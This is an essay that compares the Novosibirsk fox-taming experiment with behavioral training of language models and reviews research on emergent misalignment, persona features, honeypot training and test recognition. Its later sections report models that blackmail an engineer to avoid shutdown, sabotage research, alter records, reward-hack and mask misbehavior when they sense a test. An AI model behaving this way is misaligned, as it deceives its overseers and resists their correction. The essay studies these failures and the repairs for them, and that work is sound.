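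The idea that humans domesticated themselves is old, but according to *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, scientists often dismissed it because nobody had proposed a reason for it. Wrangham reviews nine possible reasons and favors the execution hypothesis, in which members of a group conspired to kill men who tried to dominate the others by force. Charles Darwin thought it was a mistake to call humans domesticated, because nobody had controlled their breeding for long, but he also wrote that executing and imprisoning criminals keeps them from passing on their bad qualities.

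Three of the five premises would be doubtful if executions worked like a breeder's choice. The fifth is doubtful because nobody knows how strong the selection was. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Wrangham conceding that past rates of execution are impossible to quantify.

Selection need not have been strong, however. At 25 years per generation, there would have been 12,000 generations. If heritability was 0.35, as in the foxes, and executions removed the most reactive man in every thousand before he had children, average reactivity would have fallen by about 0.0006 standard deviations per generation, or seven standard deviations in total. The calculation is unrealistic, since conspirators would often have killed the wrong man or killed him too late, and the variation would not have stayed constant. But it shows that the rate of selection matters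 less than whether its direction stayed the same. If aggressive men who escaped execution had more children than others, the effect could have vanished or reversed.

The fourth premise fails because humans pass on lessons as well as genes. A child can learn from its family that people who lose their temper come to harm, whereas a fox pup learns nothing from its grandmother's tests. Low rates of fighting within a human group could therefore persist for thousands of years with no genetic change.

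The third premise is the most doubtful. A person knows when others are watching, remembers what happened to the last bully and can wait for a better moment. Humans must therefore have varied far more than foxes in how well they could restrain themselves in front of those who would punish them. If part of this variation was heritable, selection in humans may have mostly improved restraint, as in the second row of the table.

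In *Human Social Evolution*, Dor Shilton and three colleagues similarly suggest that humans fight less within their groups than other great apes partly because they control their violence better, both emotionally and socially, and not simply because they have less urge to attack. In their view, selection favored emotional control, which lets people suppress aggression in one situation and increase it in another. This would explain how the same species can be patient with neighbors and extremely cruel to enemies.

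Shilton and colleagues also point to brain size. Most domestic mammals have smaller brains than their wild relatives, while human brains grew for most of the history of the genus *Homo*. In a study of 36 species of mammals and birds, absolute brain volume was the best predictor of self-control. This argument is stronger against the idea that early humans domesticated themselves than against Wrangham's version, which concerns only the last 300,000 years. Human brains have shrunk by about 10 percent in the last 10,000 years. Shilton and colleagues reply that many of the traits said to show self-domestication, such as greater cooperation, already existed in archaic humans, so they can't result from selection that affected only *Homo sapiens*.

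Genetic comparisons have not settled whether selection weakened the urge to attack or improved self-control. One study compared 742 genes that show signs of recent selection in modern humans with 691 such genes in dogs, cats, horses and cattle. Forty-one genes were on both lists, more than the roughly 26 expected if each list were a random sample of 20,000 genes. But one of the shared genes, BRAF, affects learning and the brain's ability to change, which is at least as consistent with improved self-control as with a weaker urge to attack.

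Bonobos are another reason not to assume that all peaceful animals resemble the tame foxes, because they may be less aggressive without being less easily upset. Brian Hare, who tested the fox pups with pointing gestures, proposed with colleagues that bonobos domesticated themselves when females formed coalitions against aggressive males. But Shilton and colleagues report that bonobos' cortisol rises more than chimpanzees' under social stress, whereas the tame foxes had weaker responses than unselected foxes.

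Supporters of self-domestication could reply that selection for emotional control is partly selection against reactive aggression. Shilton and colleagues anticipate and reject this reply, because better control need not reduce aggression overall and can increase it in some situations. The two accounts also differ on what should happen when control fails. If selection weakened the urge to attack, people with damage to the prefrontal regions that regulate emotion should still be slower to attack than chimpanzees. If it mainly improved control, the same damage should bring back much of the aggression. A fair comparison would be difficult because brain injuries affect many abilities and people with such injuries still live among others who restrain them.

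On current evidence, selection probably did both, in unknown proportions. Self-control is more likely to explain much of the change in humans than in foxes, because people could tell when others were judging them and adjust their behavior. People also remained capable of planned violence, as we would expect if their groups mainly punished open displays of temper. The execution hypothesis depends on this capacity, since the men who killed the bullies had to plan the attack and hide their intentions until it began.

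## Breeding foxes and training language models compared

The fox experiment suggests a short argument about language models:

1. Selection on visible behavior changed the foxes' disposition toward people.
2. Behavioral training also selects on visible behavior.
3. So behavioral training probably changes a model's disposition too.

This is an argument from analogy, so its conclusion can be false even if its premises are true. Its strength depends on how closely training resembles breeding in the five respects that mattered for the foxes: heritable differences in temperament, a test that provoked the right reaction, little ability to recognize the test, selection on what foxes inherit rather than what they learn, and decades of strict selection.

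Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters," while nature can act on every internal organ (quoted by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine*). The fox experiment is a partial counterexample, because breeders who selected only for behavior also changed the foxes' hormones and brains. Developers can change any of a language model's internal numerical values, but they usually decide how by judging the model's visible output.

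Few writers on AI seem to have based this argument on the Novosibirsk foxes. Most who compare training with breeding choose dogs. Boudry and Friederich point out that people bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. An anonymous blog post, *AI Is Not Trained It's Domesticated*, warns that developers who reward kind and inoffensive answers may be selecting for other things without noticing, just as people who favored wolves that didn't bite ended up with animals that had floppy ears and short snouts. The example is poor, because the fox experiment gives almost no evidence that tameness brings either trait. The warning has better support, for instance from the junglefowl that became less afraid of humans but had more conflicts with one another.

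Foxes suit the argument better than dogs because Trut's team recorded what it scored, kept the foxes' contact with people brief, and had unselected foxes for comparison. Nobody recorded how people chose among the first dogs, and dogs also learn from living in human homes.

In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, one character offers human evolution as empirical evidence that AI will be hard to align, meaning hard to make pursue what its developers intend. The other replies that she had expected evidence about AI. The same objection applies to comparisons with any animal, including foxes. The foxes show that selecting on behavior can change a disposition, but researchers would have to study a particular model to learn whether training on behavior has changed its disposition.

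### Choosing animals and adjusting parameters

A breeder chooses whole animals and cannot tell which genes made a pup calm. Each chosen fox passes on a random half of its DNA, including genes that have nothing to do with tameness. Gradient descent instead makes small adjustments to the parameters of a single model, with no population of competing models and no culling.

The mathematics is nevertheless similar. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that under a handful of assumptions the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness, the direction in which reproductive success rises fastest. One can see the relation in the version of the breeder's equation for several traits at once:

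Change in average traits = G × β

Here β lists how steeply reproductive success rises with each trait, and G is a table of the genetic variances of the traits and the covariances between them. The simplest form of gradient descent is:

Change in parameters = η × g

The list g contains each parameter's slope, which is how steeply the judged quality of the output rises as that parameter increases. The learning rate, η, is a single small number that sets the size of the step.

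Selection cannot change a trait in which the foxes don't differ genetically, however useful the change would be. Gradient descent has no such limit and can change any parameter that affects the output being judged. Both processes have side effects, because one gene can affect several traits and one parameter contributes to many outputs.

Gradient descent is also much faster than breeding. A fox breeder gets one score per animal and waits a year for the next litter. A developer who measured the slope for each of a billion parameters by trial would have to run the model about a billion times, altering one parameter each time. Backpropagation, the standard method of calculating slopes, finds all of them with about as much computation as three ordinary runs. If some set of parameters causes an unwanted behavior in many situations, gradient descent can weaken those parameters directly, so it could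 reach the cause more efficiently than breeding.

The same precision makes it easier for gradient descent to leave the cause of a behavior in place and add an exception. A breeder who wanted foxes that were calm only when they saw a striped glove would first need foxes that differed genetically in how they reacted to stripes. Gradient descent needs only parameters that respond to whatever the training situations have in common. It lowers the error on those situations in any way available, and the easiest way may be a rule that applies only there.

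A genome may also favor simple solutions more than a neural network does. It has to build a whole brain from limited instructions, so a change that makes an animal less fearful in general may be easier to encode than a list of occasions when it should keep still. A model with billions of separately adjustable parameters has room for long lists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thinks that aligning AI will be even harder for gradient descent than aligning humans was for natural selection, partly because gradient descent is less simple. The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects this in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* is similarly bleak, predicting that a detailed view of a language model's workings would reveal coincidences and hacks and nothing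 close to caring about the target. That prediction may be right, but it has not been confirmed.

### Variety that comes from human text

Belyaev's founding foxes already differed in temperament. A developer usually starts with a single model, but that model can write answers that are honest or deceptive, patient or cruel. In a common form of behavioral training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and gradient descent makes the better ones more likely. This training depends on differences among the answers, just as selection in Novosibirsk depended on differences among the foxes.

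Developers using this method can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes writes, just as a fox breeder can select only for traits that some foxes already show. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to each prompt. If 30 percent of its answers to a certain prompt are good, at least one of the 16 will be good 99.7 percent of the time. If only one answer in 1,000 is good, that chance falls to 1.6 percent. Developers can then write a good answer themselves and train the model to reproduce it, whereas a breeder can't add a missing gene to a population by selection.

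A language model trained on human writing can describe in detail what a person would want from a companion, an idea that fox DNA doesn't encode. Behavioral training may therefore only have to connect the model's behavior to a concept it already represents, such as honesty. This is one of the better reasons to expect training to do more than breeding.

But a model can represent a concept without acting on it. It could reproduce its developer's principles word for word and still write as a cruel character when a prompt called for one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that being one person requires different machinery from predicting what many people will write. A model need not have the temperament of any of the people whose text it learned from.

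The text that language models are trained on also describes many people who hide their bad behavior, such as swindlers, officials who take bribes in private, and students who cheat when the teacher leaves the room. Behaving well only when being judged is therefore part of a model's starting material. The fox breeders succeeded partly because foxes that were restrained only during the test were probably rare among the founding animals.

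Foxes also start from a narrower range of possibilities than language models do. After six decades of selection, the tame animals still have a fox's needs and a fox's brain. Breeders could count on that, but nobody knows the corresponding limits for a language model.

### Training as a kind of taming

Pope (2023) writes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the animals of one generation go through billions of steps of learning, then die, and what they learned is lost. Differences in reproduction only slightly change the balance of traits in the next generation. Answering a question from CuriousApe11 (2023), *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes says that evolution mostly designs the algorithm an animal uses to learn during its life. He adds that other researchers, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, consider such learning less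 important.

Gradient descent changes the same model that the developers are judging. This makes behavioral training closer to taming than to breeding, because one individual changes over many encounters. Unlike in taming, though, every copy of the trained model starts with the changed parameters. Trut's team moved newborns and embryos between mothers to show that the foxes had not simply learned to be friendly. No such experiment is possible with a model, because it has learned everything it does. It is still an open question whether the model has learned something general or something that holds only in training.

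Every year the breeders tested young foxes that were new to the procedure, whereas developers can train a model on the same prompts repeatedly. Each pass fits the parameters more closely to those prompts, which makes it more likely that training changes only the model's responses to them. A good score on the same prompts afterward may show little more than that the model has learned those answers.

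Developers therefore keep some prompts out of training and use them only for testing. That helps, but if they use the results to pick the version they release, they are selecting on those prompts too. If 20 versions of a model are equally good and chance moves each test score by about 2 points, the best score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Picking a version to release is selective breeding, since people choose among whole models. As Boudry and Friederich point out, people decide which systems to build, change and release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself.

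Training can apply plenty of selection to a language model, making thousands of adjustments in the time a vixen takes to raise one litter. But as with the foxes, the amount of selection does not determine which quality changes.

### A model trained to refuse

Suppose developers want a model to refuse to help with serious crimes. They mix harmful requests, such as questions about how to make a poison, with harmless ones and train the model until it refuses 99 percent of the harmful requests. The model could reach this score by acquiring a general tendency to avoid helping people do harm, or by learning to refuse direct questions that mention dangerous substances, since the harmful requests in training took that form.

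Now the developers give each model an unfamiliar job, processing orders for a chemical supplier. Nobody mentions poison, but over a week one customer places five small orders under different names that together contain the ingredients for one. The model with the changed disposition stops the last order or alerts a person, if it is capable enough to detect the pattern. The model with the narrow rule ships the order because nothing in its work resembles the requests it was trained to refuse. It may also refuse harmless requests, such as a parent asking which cleaning products are dangerous for a toddler.

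A toy calculation shows what could decide between the two outcomes. Let the model's tendency to refuse be a sum, s, of three parts: a starting value of −2, a contribution from detecting harm, and a contribution from detecting the familiar form. The probability of refusal is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

At s = −2 the model refuses 12 percent of the time. To bring refusals to 99 percent, gradient descent has to raise s to 4.6. If every harmful training request also has the familiar form and the starting value stays fixed, the two contributions must add up to 6.6. The split depends on how strongly the model registered each feature before this training. A feature that is twice as strong gets twice the change in its weight, and that weight multiplies a signal twice as large, so its contribution grows four times as fast.

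| Strength of the harm signal compared with the form signal | Contribution from harm | Contribution from form | Refusals in training | Refusals when the harm is real but the form is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as strong | 5.3 | 1.3 | 99% | 96% |
| Equal | 3.3 | 3.3 | 99% | 79% |
| Half as strong | 1.3 | 5.3 | 99% | 34% |

The strengths play the same role here as inherited variation in disposition and restraint did in the two-route model of fox breeding. The training score is identical in every row. Training longer on the same requests would barely help, because gradient descent makes corrections in proportion to the remaining error, and at 99 percent the corrections are about one ninetieth of their original size.

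Developers can address this by training the model on harmful requests in unusual forms, such as the chemical orders, on which only the harm signal can produce a refusal. They can also add harmless requests in the familiar form, on which the form signal produces a mistake. Both changes push the model toward responding to harm. Similar changes would have been much harder for the breeders, who had to judge a fox's temperament in a few minutes at a cage or in an enclosure. Developers can put a model into thousands of different situations and hire people to look for ones in which it fails, so they can more easily provoke the behavior that needs to change.

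It works only for features that someone thinks to vary, and only for faults that the judge can see. A tiger's orange coat shows what selection does when the judge's sight is limited. Deer and other prey have trouble telling orange from green, so the coat hides the tiger from them, though humans see it easily. If the people or programs that judge a model's answers have a similar blind spot, training will not remove the faults they miss.

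### A test that the model can recognize

The largest difference between foxes and language models is that a model can represent the fact that someone is testing it. If "this looks like a test" replaces the familiar form in the toy calculation, developers can no longer separate the two signals by adding the right examples, because someone or something judges the model in every training example. They can only make the training examples so similar to ordinary use that the model cannot tell the two apart, for example by taking prompts from real conversations.

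The breeders in Novosibirsk had this advantage without extra work because their test resembled a keeper's daily visit. A fox may learn to recognize a glove, but it probably cannot represent that the person wearing it is scoring it, or that the score decides whether it will breed, because it has no way to learn either fact.

A language model's training text can include articles on how developers train and test models, published test questions, and discussions of earlier models that failed. A model could infer from a suspiciously tidy scenario or an invented company name that it is probably being tested. Its good behavior could then come to depend on this inference, whether or not the model plans this.

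An AI with situational awareness, meaning it understands what it is and how people select it, might foresee that selfish traits would count against it and hide them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that deceives for this reason must already be selfish, so the scenario cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They also argue that natural selection could be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations of AI systems without the designers managing to select against it.

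Both replies are good answers to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. But they don't justify inferring a good disposition from good behavior. A model could have picked up an unwelcome tendency from human text or an earlier stage of training, without any gradual build-up. Boudry and Friederich concede that their argument does not rule out other catastrophes involving deceptive AI.

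Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily lead to masking, however. A model could recognize a test and behave as usual, just as an honest bookkeeper keeps the same books whether or not auditors are present. Still, one reason for trusting the foxes' scores doesn't apply to a model that can recognize tests, so developers need other evidence. They can get it by removing the signs of a test or by examining the model's internal calculations. They can record every one of those calculations, which nobody could do with a fox.

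### The argument from natural selection

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use a different biological comparison and reach a much darker conclusion. Natural selection favored humans only for passing on their genes, but humans acquired desires that had helped their ancestors do so, such as those for sex and sweet food. Once people could change their surroundings, they invented contraception and sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the link between what developers train an AI to do and what it ends up pursuing will be complicated and hard to predict.

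The comparison with evolution is only part of their case. They also say that some of the resulting problems will be hard to notice and correct, and that some may appear only after an AI has reflected on its own goals or built other AIs. Someone who rejects the comparison still has to answer those claims.

Pope objects that evolution never had a chance to correct the human taste for ice cream, because there was no ice cream in the ancestral environment. Developers, by contrast, can penalize a model for unwanted behavior when they see it. This is also the main reason to compare training with selective breeding rather than natural selection. Breeders and developers choose both the criterion and the situations in which they apply it, while natural selection has no goal and makes no such choices. Breeders' record of getting the dogs people wanted is fairly encouraging. Many breeds hardly ever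 attack a person unprovoked, and the breeds that do are mostly ones that people bred for aggression.

A breeder's control does not guarantee safety, though. Boudry and Friederich count an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, so an army that kept selecting its most lethal AI systems would be domesticating them. They also accept that natural selection would become the right comparison if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete without human control, as feral animals do.

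A more serious weakness of the breeding comparison is that no dog or fox has ever gained power over its breeders. When a person comes to its cage, a fox can approach, keep still, retreat or bite. A very capable AI system would have many more options, including ways to achieve its goals without anyone's consent. Even real affection might not prevent this, since a dog with superhuman abilities might still replace its owners with people who played with it more.

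Developers would find this very hard to test for. If they give a system a little power, they learn only how it behaves with that much. If they stage a fake opportunity to take over, a system capable of using a real one may well recognize that it is fake. The test would then not provoke the reaction that matters most, much as the tests at the cage never showed how Pushinka would react to footsteps in the dark.

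This objection is much weaker for ordinary behavior such as refusing harmful requests, because developers can stage those situations realistically and as often as they like. It is strongest for systems that could act against human wishes and succeed. The fox experiment offers little evidence about such systems, because the breeders always had control of the animals.

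## What training on behavior has changed in language models

Researchers can test directly whether training changes a language model's disposition or only teaches the model to mask it. They train the model on one kind of behavior, observe it in situations unlike the training, and sometimes measure its internal activity. Since 2025, such experiments have produced both results. Some narrow training changed a model's behavior in almost every situation, while some training meant to repair bad behavior removed it only from ordinary conversation.

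### Narrow training with wide effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known case of a broad change, which was for the worse. They fine-tuned, or further trained, GPT-4o, a well-behaved OpenAI model, on programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The users in the data had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

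In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set and gave every copy 44 prompts that might draw out bad behavior. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted something illegal or unethical. The copies trained on incorrect answers became misaligned whatever the field, and those trained on correct answers did not. One copy trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

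In those experiments the model imitated example answers, which show in detail how a bad adviser writes. A fox's test score carries far less information, and so does the score in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and gets a number for each. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers in a single field. It too became misaligned on unrelated questions. So scoring a narrow behavior can change a language model's behavior broadly, as it did in the foxes.

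The change is uneven, though. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes misalignment that is broad but varies from one test question to another. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse direct requests for harmful help. A developer who tested such a model only on refusals could miss the misalignment.

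### A character the model already had

Wang and colleagues compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning to find out why training on wrong answers would make it malicious. As a model processes text, its calculations produce long lists of numbers. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks these lists into many patterns, or features, each active in only a small share of texts. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it.

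Out of 2.1 million features, the team picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad answers. They added these features to the model's activity as it wrote, a technique called steering, and narrowed the list to the ten with the strongest control over misalignment. The strongest of the ten was active in quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned copies behave better. Because the behavior changed when the researchers changed the feature, the link is causal.

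Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, when a model learns to continue text by every kind of character, including malicious ones. When the model is later trained on bad code or bad advice, gradient descent makes a malicious character more active because that makes such outputs more likely. The character's other behavior then becomes more likely too. Like the tameness of the farm foxes, the broad disposition was already present in some form, and training made it more common.

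Later work supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four models whose parameters are public. This raised misalignment rates to up to 62 percent in well-behaved models and brought misaligned ones nearly back to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

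*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions of internal activity before any misaligned copy existed and compared them with random directions as a control. This addresses the objection that such features only describe damage that fine-tuning has already done. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterward.

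If training on good behavior works the same way, it might strengthen a decent character the model already has, which would then lead it to behave well in situations nobody trained it for. But a model that can play many characters can also learn to play different ones in different situations.

### A repair that failed on related questions

Emergent misalignment seemed easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the copy of GPT-4o that had learned insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct code. After fewer than 150 examples, it gave misaligned answers to the test prompts 0.1 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the rate to 0.5 percent.

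The copy trained on health advice, however, still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on correct code. The health advice had mostly stopped the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects, but it had not eliminated the insecure coding. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior were still slightly above their original level when the retraining ended.

Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether such repairs hold when a question resembles the bad training data. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

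Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on both insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, either mixed together or with the conversations second. To make the test questions resemble the insecure code data, they asked for answers formatted as Python code. They also used a dataset from Betley's original study in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Training on that dataset had seemed harmless, so they tested it again with questions that mentioned a class.

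| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a reminder of the bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for teaching purposes | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

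The most striking result is in the second row, where one helpful conversation for every nine pieces of bad code was enough to make the model look well behaved. In the OpenAI team's mixtures, misalignment still appeared on ordinary questions when three quarters of the code or a quarter of the health advice was wrong. The two teams graded answers differently, but their choice of correct examples probably matters more. OpenAI's came from the same field as the incorrect ones. Dubiński and colleagues used conversations, which look like the test questions, so the model could learn to behave well in conversation and badly around code. This masks the bad behavior without any plan to hide it, as when a model refuses only direct questions about poison.

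Retraining the model afterward worked much better than mixing. With the reminder, misaligned answers fell to 0.41 percent, and most of them came from two of the eight test questions. That is still about ten times the rate without the reminder, but the retraining did more than cover up the misalignment. The effect also depends on the model. GPT-4o, trained on the same code for teaching purposes, gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time when the question mentioned a class.

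Developers have also tried to prevent the misalignment from developing. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behavior expected, so that the model is less likely to learn it as part of its own character. Anthropic has used this in training its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on 90 question-and-answer pairs that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him. Without the added instruction, the trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of tests that used the format of those examples. Nine of ten models trained with the instruction mostly did not, but they gave that name almost every time the instruction appeared again. Some did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

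These models learned from a few thousand examples that researchers designed to be bad. In most of the experiments, the models imitated answers written by another model, whereas reinforcement learning uses a model's own answers. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong answers, the original instruction still triggered misalignment in 11.6 percent of cases, compared with 21.6 percent when it trained on another model's. Looser reminders of that instruction no longer had any effect. Ordinary reinforcement learning may therefore cause less masking than these experiments suggest, but Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model stayed misaligned in some contexts after later training on human feedback.

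### Training on the test and training on reasons

Anthropic has tried to repair a more serious fault in its own models. In 2025 it put models in invented scenarios where they could reach their goals only by causing harm, and they often did, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The company concluded that safety training at the time did not reliably prevent this.

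In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behavior to gaps in Claude 4's training. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations, but in the scenarios the model acted on its own, using tools such as email. Varying the form of the training helped the good behavior carry over to other situations. When researchers added descriptions of tools to the training conversations, the model improved faster on the scenarios, even though it never needed the tools in those conversations.

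The team first tried to fix the problem by training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like those in the test, which are called honeypots because they offer a tempting chance to misbehave. In about 10,000 training examples, the model in the scenario passed up the chance. In a second version, it also explained why the harmful action would be wrong. A third dataset replaced the honeypots with conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice. The model gave a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have.

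The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or a piece of one.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Honeypots, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, good actions with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More honeypots with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
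| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The models trained on the large honeypot set and the advice set had the same test result, but the model trained on advice did best on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misconduct. According to Kutasov and colleagues, training on honeypots lowered the measured misbehavior without reducing misalignment on audits that did not resemble the training. Anthropic had used honeypots of this type to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on these honeypots.

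The fox breeders would have seen the same result if they had bred foxes that stayed calm only at the cage. Developers also can no longer use the honeypots to detect the fault.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the model why some actions are better than others. The quality of the answers mattered, since misbehavior rose from 1 to 19 percent when the team skipped the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. But the rewriting could have improved the answers in other ways too, so this comparison does not show that better reasons made the difference. The two smaller honeypot sets are better evidence, because the model behaved well in both and they differed mainly in how it explained itself. Fox breeders could not select for anything comparable, because foxes do not give reasons for their behavior.

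Training on documents can also change a model's behavior, even without example conversations to imitate. Anthropic trained models on texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, and in one experiment the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the team tested this only on smaller models and with training aimed at preventing harm.

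Some evidence suggests that the better character is not yet the model's only one. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, an effect with no parallel in foxes. Models trained on the documents also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap persisted in Opus 4.5.

Training on documents also gives only limited protection against later bad training. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good character. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. They then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which rewarded cheating. The cheating still led to wider misalignment. The researchers ran this training only four times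 per condition, but the result agrees with Kutasov and colleagues, who do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards it.

New faults also keep appearing in situations that the fixes did not cover. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic tested leading models in other simulated workplaces and found them altering records, hiding a change to computer code, mislabeling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting on their behalf. The researchers were searching for such behavior, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common it is. They do show that a near-zero rate on one set of honeypots is weak evidence about the rate on another.

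### Repairs tested on ten faults

Anthropic's study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested ways to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and leaking personal information. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and refined the methods for up to 48 hours.

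For each fault, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five tests that differed in source and format. The researchers measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed, then took the geometric mean of those shares across tests. A poor result on one test lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two tests and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 57 percent but the geometric mean is 40 percent, and if it closes none of the gap on the third, the geometric mean is zero.

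Each fault had one further test that the agents never saw. The model trained with the top-ranked method did better than the untrained one on all ten hidden tests. The chosen methods also reduced misbehavior in nearly all comparisons when an auditing program held conversations of up to five turns with the models, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues used the hidden tests to choose which methods to audit. They made no choices based on the audit results, so the audits are a fair check.

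When the agents tried to raise the score on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. This is good evidence that varied tests help training change a more general tendency. The Novosibirsk breeders got some of the same benefit by testing pups both in a cage and in an enclosure.

Researchers already had good tests for all the repaired faults. The small models were also probably less able than leading ones to recognize that they were being tested, and the team did not check whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

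Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a stronger model. After training on about 2,400 examples prepared by Claude Sonnet 5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 65 percent on an alignment audit. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. The researchers rejected any training data that made the model recognize tests more often. However, Claude Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on this same type of audit, so the 65 percent is weaker evidence of a general change than the results on the small models.

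### What could serve as a model's cortisol

The foxes' cortisol was a useful check because the breeders had not selected for it. A similar measurement in a language model would have to reflect the model's disposition and be something that training had not directly rewarded.

A small change in a model's parameters does not show that its disposition has changed only a little. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2, a small early model, after training on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The model wrote less toxic text, but its parameters had hardly changed, and the ones that promoted toxic words were still there. This looks like a fox that has learned not to bite but has the same temperament. But later experiments showed that small changes can have wide effects. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, researchers have produced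 emergent misalignment by adding a single, very simple adjustment to a model.

The toxic persona feature is a better candidate. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on a mix of correct and incorrect answers, the feature became noticeably more active once 5 percent of the examples were incorrect, before the model gave any misaligned answers on the test. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of incorrect examples was higher.

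After a model learned to cheat on programming problems, its toxic persona feature was also more active. The model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests found that it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. The internal measurement showed a difference that the main test missed, as a cortisol measurement can in a fox that stands still.

The toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones in the main comparison, but this was an easy case. The researchers knew what misbehavior they were looking for and had picked the feature because it controlled that misbehavior. They had also fine-tuned the model only briefly, so there was little else to find. In a harder version, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without any test for misalignment, and the feature was still among the top 100 of 2.1 million. A researcher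 who didn't already know which feature mattered would have had to interpret the whole list, and might still not have recognized it.

A feature can also be active for harmless reasons. For example, a feature that responds to malicious characters should be active when a model summarizes a crime novel. Researchers therefore have to compare models on the same prompts, just as the fox researchers compared cortisol levels in foxes that had been handled the same way.

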